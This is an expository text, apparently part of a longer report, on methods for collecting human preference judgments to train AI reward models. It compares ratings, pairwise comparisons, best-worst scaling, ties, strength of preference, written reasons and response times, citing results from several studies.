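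But the theorem covers only comparisons derived from ratings. It would apply to human comparisons if people compared two items by privately rating each one, with the same errors as in an ordinary rating, and picking the one with the higher number. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested whether people compare this way. They set up seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. For each task, they randomly assigned each of 100 people to one of two versions. In one version, people gave a number for each item, such as the share of a box that a circle fills. In the other, they saw the items in pairs and chose which had the larger number.

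To compare the two versions, the researchers converted the numbers into choices and counted a tie as half an error. Five tasks had correct answers, but the taglines and search results did not, so for those the table shows how often people's choices disagreed.

| Task | Error when comparing | Error when rating | Median time comparing | Median time rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
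| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Frequencies of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Relevance of image search results | 22% (disagreement) | 27% (disagreement) | 105 s | 185 s |
| Quality of product taglines | 29% (disagreement) | 31% (disagreement) | 251 s | 342 s |

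People who compared did better on every task, so they were apparently doing something other than rating each item and picking the higher number. This makes sense for the city distances, because someone may have little idea how many kilometres separate two cities and still be sure that another two are further apart. The numerical estimates put the distances in the right order only 54% of the time, barely better than guessing.

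The advantage was smallest for the taglines, which people judged on originality, clarity and relevance. Of the seven tasks, judging taglines is probably the most like judging chatbot answers.

These times cover the whole task, not each answer. If each question appeared in only one pair, the people who compared gave half as many answers as the people who rated. On that assumption, comparing two city distances took about 10 seconds and estimating one took 19. Comparing two taglines took 50 seconds, which is longer than the 34 seconds it took to rate one but shorter than rating both.

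The caption study also found that raters disagreed less when they compared captions than when they scored them. When Minni and colleagues converted the scores into choices, two raters made the same choice 85% of the time. When raters compared captions directly, they agreed on 95% of comparisons between different images and 90% of comparisons between two captions for the same image. The 95% figure makes comparisons look more reliable than they are, because those pairs differed by an average of 2.57 points on the original dataset's five-point scale, which made most of the choices easy.

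The same-image comparisons are a fairer test. The captions in these comparisons differed by only 1.16 points on average, while the ten captions that people rated differed by an average of 1.39. The raters agreed more often when comparing, even though the captions were closer in quality. But this result comes from ten questions and eight people.

We can measure how much information is lost by using comparisons instead of ratings, separately from any change in human error, if we derive the comparisons from ratings. The data-processing inequality then applies. Minni and colleagues trained one model on average ratings of image captions and another on the same number of comparisons derived from those ratings. The rank correlation between a model's scores and people's ratings of new captions was 0.811 for the model trained on ratings and 0.800 for the model trained on comparisons. The gap was larger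 for the ordinary correlation, which also depends on the spacing of the scores (0.908 versus 0.874).

Bethi and colleagues did something similar with paintings, deriving up to ten comparisons for each one. Models trained on comparisons performed within 5–10% of those trained on ratings for paintings of recognizable scenes, but the gap was larger for abstract paintings.

In these cases, comparisons lost little of the information needed to rank the items. Thurstone's model may explain why. In the model, a rater perceives the gap between two items with some random error, and a comparison records only which item seemed better. If the items are almost equally good, that choice retains 2/π, or about 64%, of the statistical information we would have if we could record the perceived gap as a number. If the true gap is twice the standard deviation of the error, the choice retains only 13%, because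 nearly everyone picks the better item whether the gap is that size or larger.

So for a close pair, one comparison gives more information than two ratings if its error is at least 20% smaller than the error in the difference between the ratings (the square root of 0.64 is 0.8). The required reduction is actually somewhat smaller, because rounding ratings to a five-point scale also loses information. If all the tagline pairs were equally far apart, the drop in disagreement from 31% to 29% would mean an error only about 6% smaller, which is probably not enough unless comparing also saves time.

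**Does the answer change with more data?** Shah and colleagues proved a result about this for whole sets of items. Suppose raters make *n* judgments, spread evenly over *d* items or over all the pairs of those items. The researchers looked at the minimax risk, which is the expected error of the best possible estimation method when the true scores are the hardest ones for it. Under their model of ratings, the average squared error per item is

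*d*σ² / *n*,

where σ is the standard deviation of the error in one rating. With 100 items and 1,000 ratings, this is σ²/10. For comparisons, the risk is also proportional to *d*σ²/*n*, with σ now standing for the error in one comparison. The constant in front depends on how far apart the true scores are relative to that error, but not on the number of items or judgments.

In both formats, doubling the number of judgments halves the squared error, and doubling the number of items doubles it. A format with a large advantage at 1,000 judgments will therefore still have an advantage when each format has 100,000. The choice between formats depends on the error in a single judgment.

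The theorem doesn't specify how small that error must be for comparing to be better than rating. When the highest true score is one standard deviation of the error above the average, the theorem's upper limit on the risk of comparing is more than 500 million times its lower limit. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) narrowed the gap between such limits to a constant factor and extended the result to a broader family of models that includes Bradley–Terry. For a particular project, the 2014 paper recommends a pilot in which people use both formats to answer a few questions with known answers. This works for factual accuracy but not for qualities like humor, which have no known answers.

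### The same experts in both formats

In the seven tasks, different people did the rating and the comparing. Zhao and colleagues had the same specialists do both, so differences between people can't explain their results. After rating all the paintings, the specialists rested for two days and then compared pairs from the same set, choosing A, B or a tie for each of the five qualities. They judged 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs in each category. In all, they made 45,900 comparisons and 3,750 ratings.

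The researchers then turned each specialist's judgments into a ranking and checked how well the rankings agreed. Kendall's W averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Comparisons did better in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality. Split-half correlations averaged 0.836 for comparisons and 0.757 for ratings.

Leniency can't be the reason, because W depends only on how each specialist ordered the paintings. The coarse scale may be part of the reason, because with five possible scores for 50 paintings, each specialist's ratings contain many ties.

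A bigger problem is that the two methods used different numbers of judgments. A specialist's comparison ranking places each painting using about 24 comparisons, while the rating ranking uses a single score. Averaging over 24 judgments removes much of the random error, so the comparison rankings might have agreed better even if each comparison were no more accurate than a rating.

Zhao and colleagues write that they ran control experiments with equal numbers of judgments and equal numbers of specialists, and that the advantage is "intrinsic to the protocol", but their appendices support a narrower conclusion.

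The first control converted the ratings into a winner or a tie for each of the same 612 pairs. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.306 for these derived results and 0.373 for the direct comparisons. All five specialists agreed on 28.7% of pairs in the derived results and 42.4% in the direct comparisons. This control equalizes the number of results but not the number of judgments, because all 612 derived results come from just 50 ratings.

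The control is still informative because each result depends on two ratings or one comparison, rather than an average of 24 judgments. It suggests that these specialists agreed more about a pair when they compared the paintings directly, though some of that difference may again come from ties on the five-point scale.

In the second control, the researchers drew the same number of specialists for each method. The ranking from one specialist's comparisons had an average correlation of 0.860 with the full panel's, against 0.791 for one specialist's ratings. But a specialist spent about 7 hours comparing and half an hour rating. Three specialists' ratings, which took about an hour and a half in total, had a correlation of 0.910 with the full panel's.

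These figures are only roughly comparable, because the researchers measured each format against its own five-person ranking. They do suggest that spending the money for one specialist's comparisons on several specialists' ratings might have produced a more stable ranking. A fairer test would give both formats the same number of hours. It would also vary the task order, because these specialists already knew all the paintings when they compared them.

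### Seeing both items at once

An annotator who compares two items gives a different kind of answer from one who rates them, and also sees both items together. A study of machine translation helps separate the effects of these two differences.

Professional translators often evaluate machine translation by marking each error and recording its type and severity. A formula then computes a score from these records. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) compared three evaluation methods. Translators marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two translations side by side, or only chose the better of two translations. The same three translators judged each text in all three ways.

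Krippendorff's alpha measured how well the translators agreed on which translation was better:

| Languages | Marking errors, one translation | Marking errors, side by side | Choosing the better one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 0.218 | 0.251 | 0.238 |
| English to German | 0.235 | 0.359 | 0.240 |

Simply choosing the better translation raised agreement very little. The clearest improvement came when translators still marked errors, but with both translations in view.

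This may be because the translators treated the two translations more evenly. Two translations of a sentence often share an error, and someone who sees them at different times may mark it in one and miss it in the other. On one measure, seeing both translations side by side raised the translators' consistency in marking shared errors from 27% to 68% for Chinese to English, and from 45% to 79% for English to German. Their consistency also improved, though less, for pairs of translations they had not seen together.

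The researchers estimate that choosing the better of two translations costs about a third less than marking errors in one translation at a time. Both methods ranked the two systems in the same order in nine of the ten pairs of translation systems tested. Choosing the better translation showed a statistically significant difference in eight pairs, compared with six for marking errors. In the one pair where the order differed, the translators' choices showed no significant difference.

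The translators marked single translations in 2023 and did the side-by-side work in 2024, so more experience or changed habits could account for some of the results. In both side-by-side formats, translators agreed most on the shortest texts. Song and colleagues suggest that longer texts are harder to compare, which would also apply to long chatbot answers.

A developer could show annotators two chatbot answers together and ask for a score or a list of faults for each. This would cost more than asking only which answer is better, but it would record how good each one is.

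### Putting comparisons on a scale

Ranking answers is enough to pick the best one, but not to decide whether any of them is good. If two answers both recommend a dangerous dose of a medicine, a rater who has to choose will still pick one, and the data won't show that both are unacceptable. Ratings would show this, because both answers would score badly.

Zhao and colleagues used their specialists' ratings to supply the scale and their comparisons to supply the order. For each quality in each category, they proceeded as follows:

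1. They looked for paintings whose ratings averaged about 2, 3 or 4 and on which the specialists disagreed least. They chose up to two at each level and called these paintings anchors.
2. They computed scores from the comparisons with Elo, a method from chess. Every painting starts at 1,500. After each comparison, the winner's score rises and the loser's falls, by more if the result was unexpected.
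3. After each pass through the comparisons, they moved every anchor 15% of the way towards a target based on its rating. The targets for neighbouring ratings were 400 points apart. For example, an anchor with a target of 1,900 that had drifted to 1,800 would move to 1,815, and later comparisons would then pull other paintings' scores along with it.
4. After 150 passes, they converted each score *q* to the five-point scale with an S-shaped curve, 1 + 4 / (1 + exp(−(*aq* + *b*))). They chose *a* and *b* to fit the anchors.

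Repeating the process with Davidson's version of the Bradley–Terry model, as a check, gave final scores that differed by an average of 0.16 points on the five-point scale, or 0.28 without anchors. The order of the paintings was almost identical either way, with rank correlations above 0.99, so the anchors affected only the scale.

This shows that the scores don't depend much on which of the two methods is used. The scores could still be wrong, since both methods relied on the same comparisons and anchors. If the specialists all misunderstood what a 3 was supposed to mean, both sets of scores would reflect that mistake. Still, adding the scale took little time, since the ratings took only about 7 of the project's 115 hours.

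### When the two formats disagree

Combining ratings with comparisons makes sense only if both measure roughly the same thing. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) found that they led to different preferences for 59% of the answer pairs it tested. Alpaca-7B, a small language model, wrote the answers in response to a range of instructions. Thirteen crowd workers rated individual answers from 1 to 7, and thirteen others compared the same answers in 500 pairs. For each pair, the researchers combined three people's judgments in each format before checking whether the two formats agreed.

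Most of these differences involved ties. In 45% of all pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, while the two formats gave different winners in only 14%. When both produced a winner, it was the same one about two thirds of the time. Ties were especially common with ratings, probably because about 80% of the answers scored above 4, which left little room to tell them apart.

The two groups would have disagreed somewhat even if they had used the same format. Among the people who compared answers, a fourth rater matched the combined choice of three others only 62.7% of the time, counting half a match when just one side called a tie. To isolate the effect of the format, we would need to know how often two separate groups disagree when both compare or both rate.

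Even so, the two formats agreed on only 41% of pairs. Chance alone would produce about 33% agreement, given how often each format produced ties and wins, so kappa is only 0.11. Leaving out every pair with a tie raises kappa to 0.32.

The same pattern appeared when a single AI model, GPT-3.5, both rated and compared the answers. Its ratings and comparisons led to different results for 58% of about 42,000 pairs, again mostly because of ties, so differences between people can't be the whole explanation.

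The raters' explanations suggest that the format can change which qualities people notice. In one case, people comparing two answers liked one for being dense with information and found the other dull. People rating the answers individually marked down the first for that density and for not following the instructions, and gave the second an average score. Someone who sees one answer mainly has the instructions to judge it against, while someone who sees two may pay more attention to how they differ.

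Bansal and colleagues also tried a mixed format, in which raters saw two answers together and scored each from 1 to 7. For 58% of 500 pairs, the preference implied by these scores differed from the one implied by ratings of each answer alone. Seeing a second answer may therefore change people's scores even when the scale stays the same, which fits the results from translation.

The format also affected which trained model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. For each of 553 new instructions, they used each reward model to pick the best of 64 answers written by Alpaca-7B. Human raters then judged the chosen answers against those of a stronger model, DaVinci-003.

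When the raters compared answers, Alpaca-7B won 33.9% of the time without a reward model, 39.2% with one trained on ratings, and 45.1% with one trained on comparisons. When they rated answers individually, the reward model trained on ratings raised the win rate by 5.0 percentage points, and the one trained on comparisons raised it by 4.3.

The researchers say that each evaluation format favours the reward model trained in the same format. The evidence that ratings favour the model trained on ratings is weak. With 553 instructions, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the ratings show no real difference between the two reward models. The comparisons show a sizeable difference in favour of the model trained on comparisons. A developer who evaluated only with comparisons would conclude that training on comparisons had doubled the improvement, but would have found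 no difference using only ratings.

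## Rankings, ties, strength of preference and written reasons

A choice between two answers records only which one the rater prefers. Raters could also rank several answers, mark two as equal, state how much better one is, or explain their choice. Collecting this extra information takes time that raters could spend on more comparisons, so it is worthwhile only if it improves the final scores or the trained model more than those comparisons would.

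### The best and worst of four

In best–worst scaling, a rater sees several items, usually four, and picks the best and the worst. If the rater picks A as the best of A, B, C and D, and D as the worst, we know that A beats the other three and that B and C both beat D. These two choices settle five of the six pairs, leaving only the order of B and C unknown.

Picking only the best and worst items settles a smaller share of the pairs as the set grows. With *K* items, it settles 2*K* − 3 of the *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 15 of 36 when *K* is 9. InstructGPT's raters ranked up to nine answers in full, which settles every pair, but raters also have to order the mediocre answers.

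Researchers usually score each item by counting:

score = (times chosen best − times chosen worst) / times shown.

An item that appears in eight sets and is chosen as best in three and worst in one scores (3 − 1) / 8 = 0.25, on a scale from −1 to 1. This score doesn't account for the other items in each set, so an item that happened to appear with strong ones scores too low. Showing each item in several different sets reduces this problem.

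Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, had crowd workers judge how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases were, using both a rating scale and best–worst scaling. In the rating format, 20 workers rated each term from −4 to 4. In the best–worst format, each term appeared in eight sets of four, and ten workers judged each set. Each format used about 64,000 annotations, counting each rating or judged set as one.

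Over 100 random splits of the annotations, the average split-half correlation was 0.98 for best–worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. Best–worst scaling reached 0.95 with three annotations per term in each half, while ratings needed ten. The gap in correlation was much wider for some difficult phrases. For 83 positive phrases that contain a negative word, such as "nothing wrong", the correlation was 0.79 for best–worst scaling and 0.17 for ratings.

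One problem with ratings was that individual workers were inconsistent. When the same worker rated a term twice, the two ratings differed 37% of the time, by an average of 1.27 points.

Comparing three annotations per term with ten overstates the efficiency of best–worst scaling, because each of its annotations covers four terms. Best–worst scaling required fewer questions than the rating format, but raters saw each term 12 times rather than ten. Kiritchenko and Mohammad did not measure the effort per question.

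*Baby Bear* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2022 estimate by Glenn and colleagues that best–worst scaling takes about 4.5 times as long as assigning items to categories. If one best–worst question took 4.5 times as long as one rating, three questions would take as long as 13.5 ratings, and the rating scale would reach 0.95 in less time. The two methods would take equal time if a best–worst question took about 3.3 times as long as a rating. The ratio may well be lower than that when annotators compare four single words, but probably not when they compare four long chatbot answers.

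Best-worst scaling is still used for short texts. For *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), a study of excessive praise by language models, annotators picked the most and least intense of four sentences in 718 comparisons. In *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling* (2025), both people and language models made the choices. Its annotators apparently found the worst text easier to identify than the best, though the researchers suspect this was peculiar to their texts.

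### Sorting by repeated questions, or using a slider

Counting gives a rough score to every item, but a large collection needs many questions before neighbouring items separate. Han and colleagues tried to get a finer order by repeating best–worst questions in rounds, much as the Quicksort algorithm sorts a list:

1. They draw four items at random and mark the best and the worst. These two become reference items, and the other two go into a middle group.
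2. Each further question shows a rater both reference items and two new ones. New items that beat the top reference go into an upper group, those that lose to the bottom reference go into a lower group, and the rest join the middle group.
3. The references join the upper and lower groups, and the procedure starts again inside each group.

One round gives three ordered groups, two rounds give nine, and *k* rounds give 3^*k*. Raters see every item again in each round, so *k* rounds take about *k* times as much rating work as one.

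The groups will usually differ in size. On average, the best of four random items is at the 80th percentile and the worst is at the 20th, so the middle group should receive about 60% of the items in each round. After three rounds there are 27 groups, but the central one would hold about a fifth of all the items. Later rounds also can't move an item out of the wrong group, because they only reorder items within each group.

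Han and colleagues collected 4,000 annotations of Amazon product reviews in three such rounds, with one worker per question. They then looked for a cheaper format that would give a similar order. For 100 of the reviews, they collected ten ratings each on a seven-point scale, on a slider, and on a blank line that workers click. They also tried each format with separate questions about positive and negative feelings, which generally made the ratings less reliable.

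The simple slider and the seven-point scale did equally well on most measures. Average ratings from each had a correlation of 0.881 with the reviewers' own star ratings. The slider was faster, and a single slider rating matched the best–worst order more closely than a single seven-point rating did. Han and colleagues therefore recommend direct ratings for large collections. This is consistent with Kiritchenko and Mohammad's result, because a rating can be less reliable than a best–worst question but still be the better choice if it is cheap enough to repeat.

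They next trained a small language model, RoBERTa, on pairs of slider-rated reviews to score the more positive review higher, by a margin that depended on the gap between the ratings. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.66 with the best–worst order after training on 500 annotations, and 0.73 after 4,000. Pairing only ratings by the same worker, which should cancel out differences in leniency between workers, gave correlations of 0.59 and 0.72. With little data, the number of pairs mattered more than whether both ratings in a pair came from the same worker.

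The results were much worse for conversation. When workers used the slider to judge replies written by people and chatbots, the model's correlation with their ratings was only about 0.3. The correlation between workers was also about 0.3, which Han and colleagues take as a sign that the model was approaching human performance. It also suggests that one person's slider rating of a reply poorly predicts another person's. People seem to agree far less on what makes a reply good than on what makes a product review positive.

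### Whether to allow ties

If two answers are equally good and the rater has to pick one, the choice is close to random. This does little harm when many people judge the pair, because their choices split evenly, which is the correct result. In reward modelling, however, a pair often gets a single judgment, and training then raises one answer's score over the other's even though neither is better.

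A tie option avoids this but lets raters skip difficult choices. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), three people judged the same 150 pairs of answers, and two of them marked 39% and 34% of the pairs as ties. A closer reading might have revealed differences between the answers in some of these pairs.

Ties carry information. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) finds that ties in preference data occur mostly in close contests, with a correlation of −0.575 between a pair's tie rate and its margin of victory. Discarding ties therefore makes contests look more decisive than they were. Suppose raters choose model A 40 times and model B 20 times, and call 40 ties. Without the ties, A wins 67% of the time. If each tie counts as half a win for both, A wins 60%. The AI company Cohere counts ties as half-wins in *Command A* (2025), its report on the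 language model of that name. Davidson's model, described earlier, goes further and treats each tie as evidence that the two latent scores are close.

A "tie" can also mean either that both answers are excellent or that both are useless, and a developer would want to know which. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) therefore gave annotators separate options for "tie" and "both bad / cannot judge".

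In other ties, each item is better in a different way. *EditReward* (2025), a project on judging edited images, looks for such ties and puts each pair into the training data twice, once with each image as the winner. It reports smoother training as a result. Under the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, the two opposite labels pull the images' scores together, as a tie should.

Tiered rankings let raters combine an order with ties. For *EditScore* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), another project on image editing, experts ranked five edited versions of an image and could put several in the same tier, so they didn't have to invent differences. The ranking 3|12|45 means that image 3 is best, images 1 and 2 share second place, and images 4 and 5 share last place. Eight of the ten pairs have a winner, and the researchers drop the two tied pairs.

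Two experts discussed each set of edited images until they agreed on a ranking. They ranked each set separately on how well the edit followed the instruction, how well it preserved the rest of the image, and overall quality, which produced 3,072 pairs. The rankings from one pair of experts matched the majority view of the whole expert pool more than 97% of the time. Discussion can correct an oversight, but it can also let the more confident person decide, so agreement reached this way is weaker evidence than agreement between people who worked alone. The test set contains only pairs in which the experts saw a difference, so a reward model's accuracy on it doesn't measure how the model handles nearly equal images.

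### Ratings, strength and reasons for the same answers

With Nvidia's HelpSteer2 dataset, researchers can compare several kinds of annotation question on the same material. It contains about 10,000 prompts with two answers each. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) describes how three to five annotators judged each pair. Each annotator first rated both answers on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, then marked one answer as slightly better, better or much better than the other and wrote a justification.

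The form had no tie option, because the researchers wanted annotators to look harder for small differences. Annotators could decline to choose only if both answers were so bad that picking a winner was pointless. The instructions told them to prefer the shorter answer if the two seemed equal in every other respect. This rule makes annotators' choices more consistent, but every pair decided by it trains the reward model to favor shorter answers, whether or not users prefer them.

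Forcing a choice did not get rid of ties. The researchers took the three most similar judgments for each pair, averaged them on a scale from −3 to 3, and rounded the result. The result was zero for 22% of pairs, typically because annotators had slight preferences in opposite directions. Some annotators wrote that the answers were equal even though they had to choose one. The researchers removed the tied pairs and the 10% on which even the three closest judgments were far apart, which left 7,118 pairs.

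Agreement, measured by a version of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more, rose from 0.489 for the raw judgments to 0.878 for the final data. Most of that rise was inevitable, because discarding the judgments that differ most always increases agreement, so 0.489 better describes how much annotators agreed about strength of preference. The filtering still seems useful, because reward models trained without it scored 1.0 to 1.4 points lower on the test described below.

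Comparisons also revealed differences that the ratings had missed. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still had a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases.

The researchers trained reward models on each kind of judgment, all starting from the language model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They then compared the reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks that each involve identifying the better of two answers.

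| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, without strength | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then comparisons weighted by strength | 93.7 |
| Written reasons followed by a verdict | 88.1 |
| Verdict alone, in the same format | 90.0 |

Ratings and strength-weighted comparisons did about equally well, and using ratings first and then comparisons did best. Replacing the second-stage comparisons with ones derived from the ratings gave only 92.9, which suggests that the real comparisons added information the ratings lacked.

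These differences are small. A score near 93 on 2,985 tasks has a standard error of roughly half a point. The researchers also picked the version of each model that scored highest on RewardBench itself. When they removed 42 training prompts that partly overlapped with the test, the best score in the table fell from 93.7 to 93.3.

In a second test, which gave a clearer result, the researchers used DPO to train one language model on the comparisons and another on comparisons derived from the ratings. On AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model, the first model had a win rate of 40.4% and the second had 32.6%.

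Whether strength ratings helped depended on the loss function. The version that helped multiplies the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss by 1, 2 or 3, depending on how much better annotators thought the winner was. An older version subtracts that number from the gap between the two scores before computing the loss, so a "much better" answer has to lead by a wide margin. This older version scored 91.5, no better than ignoring strength.

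Suppose annotators call one answer much better than another and the model correctly scores it 1 point higher. The ordinary loss is 0.31, the multiplied loss is 0.94 and the margin loss is 2.13. If the model instead scores that answer 3 points lower, the losses are 3.05, 9.15 and 6.00. Multiplying concentrates training on serious mistakes, whereas the margin also penalizes predictions that were already right. The margin version assumes that one step on the annotators' scale equals one point on the model's, which the data do not guarantee.

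Strength of preference matters less when the only goal is to rank a few models. Cohere's annotators distinguished "slightly better" from "much better", and using the distinction did not change the order of the models. Cohere still found it useful because it made annotators more confident in their answers.

### What written reasons add

Written justifications are the most expensive of these additions, averaging about four sentences each in HelpSteer2. A model trained to write a justification before its verdict scored 88.1 on RewardBench, below the 90.0 of a model trained to give only the verdict. The 88.1 came from training on up to three justifications per pair; with one, the score was 86.1. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the model can infer why an answer is better without them, but warn that a larger dataset or more structured justifications might change the result.

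Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, did benefit from written reasons by using them differently. They started from HelpSteer3, a later dataset in which experts explain their preferences, and had a language model break each explanation into a checklist of specific points. For one pair of advertisements, two of the points were that answer A left out the product's name and that it exceeded the 100-character limit.

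The reward model then lists its own reasons and gives a verdict. During training, a wrong verdict gets a reward of zero. The reward for a correct verdict depends on how many of the human points the model found, with more credit for those early in its list, so a correct verdict for unrelated reasons also gets zero.

This method beat training on verdicts alone by 3 points on one benchmark and 7 on another. It also reversed the tendency of verdict-only training to make the models' reasons less like people's over time. Much of what the model learned in HelpSteer2-Preference may have been wording, because it had to imitate whole free-form paragraphs. A checklist leaves the wording out. But the new method still relies on language models to write the checklists and match the reasons, and the two studies used different data, so the format of the reasons may not fully explain the difference in results.

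Reasons also let a developer check what raters were paying attention to. A language model classified 61% of the HelpSteer2 justifications as discussing correctness, 24% as discussing length, and only 6% as mentioning stylistic qualities such as friendliness or persuasiveness. The researchers take this as a sign that annotators followed the instruction to focus on substance. But raters can only report the influences they notice, so a rater who trusts an answer because it sounds confident will probably write that it is accurate.

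### Response time as a sign of strength

Response time might reveal the strength of a preference without an extra question. The usual explanation comes from psychology's drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until it favours one of them strongly enough. This takes less time when one option is much better than when the two are nearly equal and the evidence shifts back and forth, so a faster choice suggests a stronger preference.

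Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a simple version of this model. It gives the same choice probabilities as the Bradley–Terry model, but also predicts how long a choice takes:

| Gap between latent scores | Better option wins | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |

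A gap of 1 here equals a gap of 2 in the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula, and the unit of time is arbitrary. When the gap grows from 2 to 3, the choices hardly change, but the average response time falls by almost a third. Response times are therefore most useful for strong preferences, where choices provide the least information about the size of the gap. If we count a choice of the first option as 1 and a choice of the second as −1, the gap is the average choice divided by the average time.

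Response times could also help when raters disagree. Suppose seven in ten people prefer answer A by a gap of 1, and the other three prefer B by a gap of 3. A wins about 62% of the choices, although the average preference slightly favours B (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2). Choices alone can't reveal this, but under the model, votes for B take only a little over half as long as votes for A. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that times and choices together can recover the average preference even if each anonymous rater makes only one choice. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) gives a related theoretical result on adapting a reward model to people who aren't in its training data.

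Echenique and colleagues' main analysis assumes that everyone needs the same amount of evidence before deciding. If some people are more cautious than others, a slow choice may come from a cautious person with a strong preference. The method also treats a quick choice as a sign of a strong preference, but the rater may have been quick because they didn't read both answers.

Most of the evidence for using response times comes from simulations or from tasks unlike chatbot annotation. Sawarni and colleagues used real images but simulated both the choices and the response times. Echenique and colleagues tested their method on synthetic data and on people's choices between earlier and later rewards. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyses 31,854 real decisions about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The average response time was 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally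 close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. However, a single response time carried only 0.035 bits of information about the size of the difference.

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, tested response times from real annotation of chatbot answers. Because some people are faster than others, their method compares times only within one person's work. It ranks that person's decisions from fastest to slowest, then uses the Plackett–Luce model to train the reward model to predict larger reward gaps for the faster ones. With simulated times, the method matched ordinary training while using 61–83% as much data.

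The advantage disappeared with real response times. The researchers found that response time was not a useful sign of preference strength in MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair of answers. They suggest this was because people also had to state how strong their preference was, judge several qualities separately and justify their choices, all of which took time. Reading time probably also interferes, because a long answer slows everyone down however clear the choice is. A project that wants to use response times should at least record when the rater makes the choice, separately from when they submit the form.

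Asking people whether their preference was clear or slight raised the score on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Treating a preference as stronger when all four annotators agreed raised the score by 3.0 points, and this method matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs. However, a project that doesn't already collect several judgments of each pair would have to collect more to use it.

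## Choosing comparisons to rank a fixed set of items

If a project can pay for 1,000 comparisons among 100 items, each item will appear in 20 of them on average, and about four fifths of the 4,950 possible pairs will never be compared. The project can draw its pairs at random before the work starts or use active selection, in which the answers so far determine the next pairs. Active selection can save a lot of work when the goal is to find the best few items. It saves less when every item needs an accurate score, and it can make the results look more reliable than they are.

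### How much one comparison reveals

In the Bradley–Terry model, one comparison gives this much information about the gap between two scores:

I = p(1 − p),

where *p* is the chance that the first item wins. This is Fisher information, a standard statistical measure. If raters compare the same pair *n* times, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 1 / √(*n*I).

| Chance that the better item wins | Information | Comparisons needed to match one even pair |
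|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 67% | 0.22 | 1.1 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 2.8 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 25 |

Random pairing produces many lopsided pairs, but the waste is limited. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.9. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) reports that the assessment researcher Tom Bramley considers this spread realistic for school work. The average information from a random pair is then about 0.12, half the maximum, so perfect pairing could at most double the information per comparison. The possible saving is larger if the scores are more spread out.

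Comparing two evenly matched items gives the most information about the gap between their scores, but their order is also the hardest to determine. Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on averages, gives a number of comparisons that will keep the chance of a wrong majority below 5%. That number is 10 if the better item wins 90% of the time, 150 if it wins 60% of the time, and about 15,000 if it wins 51% of the time. A method that always chooses evenly matched pairs can therefore use many of its comparisons on near-ties whose order hardly matters.

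### Three ways to choose the next pair

**Sorting and Swiss tournaments.** Quicksort picks one item, compares all the others with it, splits them into better and worse, and repeats this within each group. It sorts 100 items in about 650 comparisons on average if every answer is correct. With human raters, one wrong answer can leave an item permanently in the wrong group.

A Swiss tournament, a format from chess, gives items more chances to recover:

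1. Pair all the items at random and give each winner a point.
2. In every later round, pair items that have the same number of points, or nearly the same.
3. After the last round, rank the items by points or fit a model to all the results.

With 100 items, each round takes 50 comparisons. After four rounds, about 6 items have four points, 25 have three, 38 have two, 25 have one and 6 have none. The best and worst items separate quickly, but many in the middle remain tied.

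**Elimination with confidence bounds.** Heckel, Shah and colleagues (2016), in *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help*, rank items by average win rate, which is an item's chance of beating a randomly chosen other item. To find the top 10 of 100, their algorithm works as follows:

1. Compare every undecided item with a random opponent and update its win rate.
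2. Sort the undecided items by win rate and calculate a margin of error, which shrinks with each round.
3. Accept an item if its win rate is higher than that of the item just below the cut-off by more than the margin. Reject it if its win rate is lower than that of the item just above the cut-off by more than the margin.
4. Adjust the number of places left and repeat until no item is undecided.

Raters then stop comparing clear winners and losers, except when one comes up as a random opponent. With more cut-offs, the same procedure produces a full ranking. The method doesn't assume the Bradley–Terry model.

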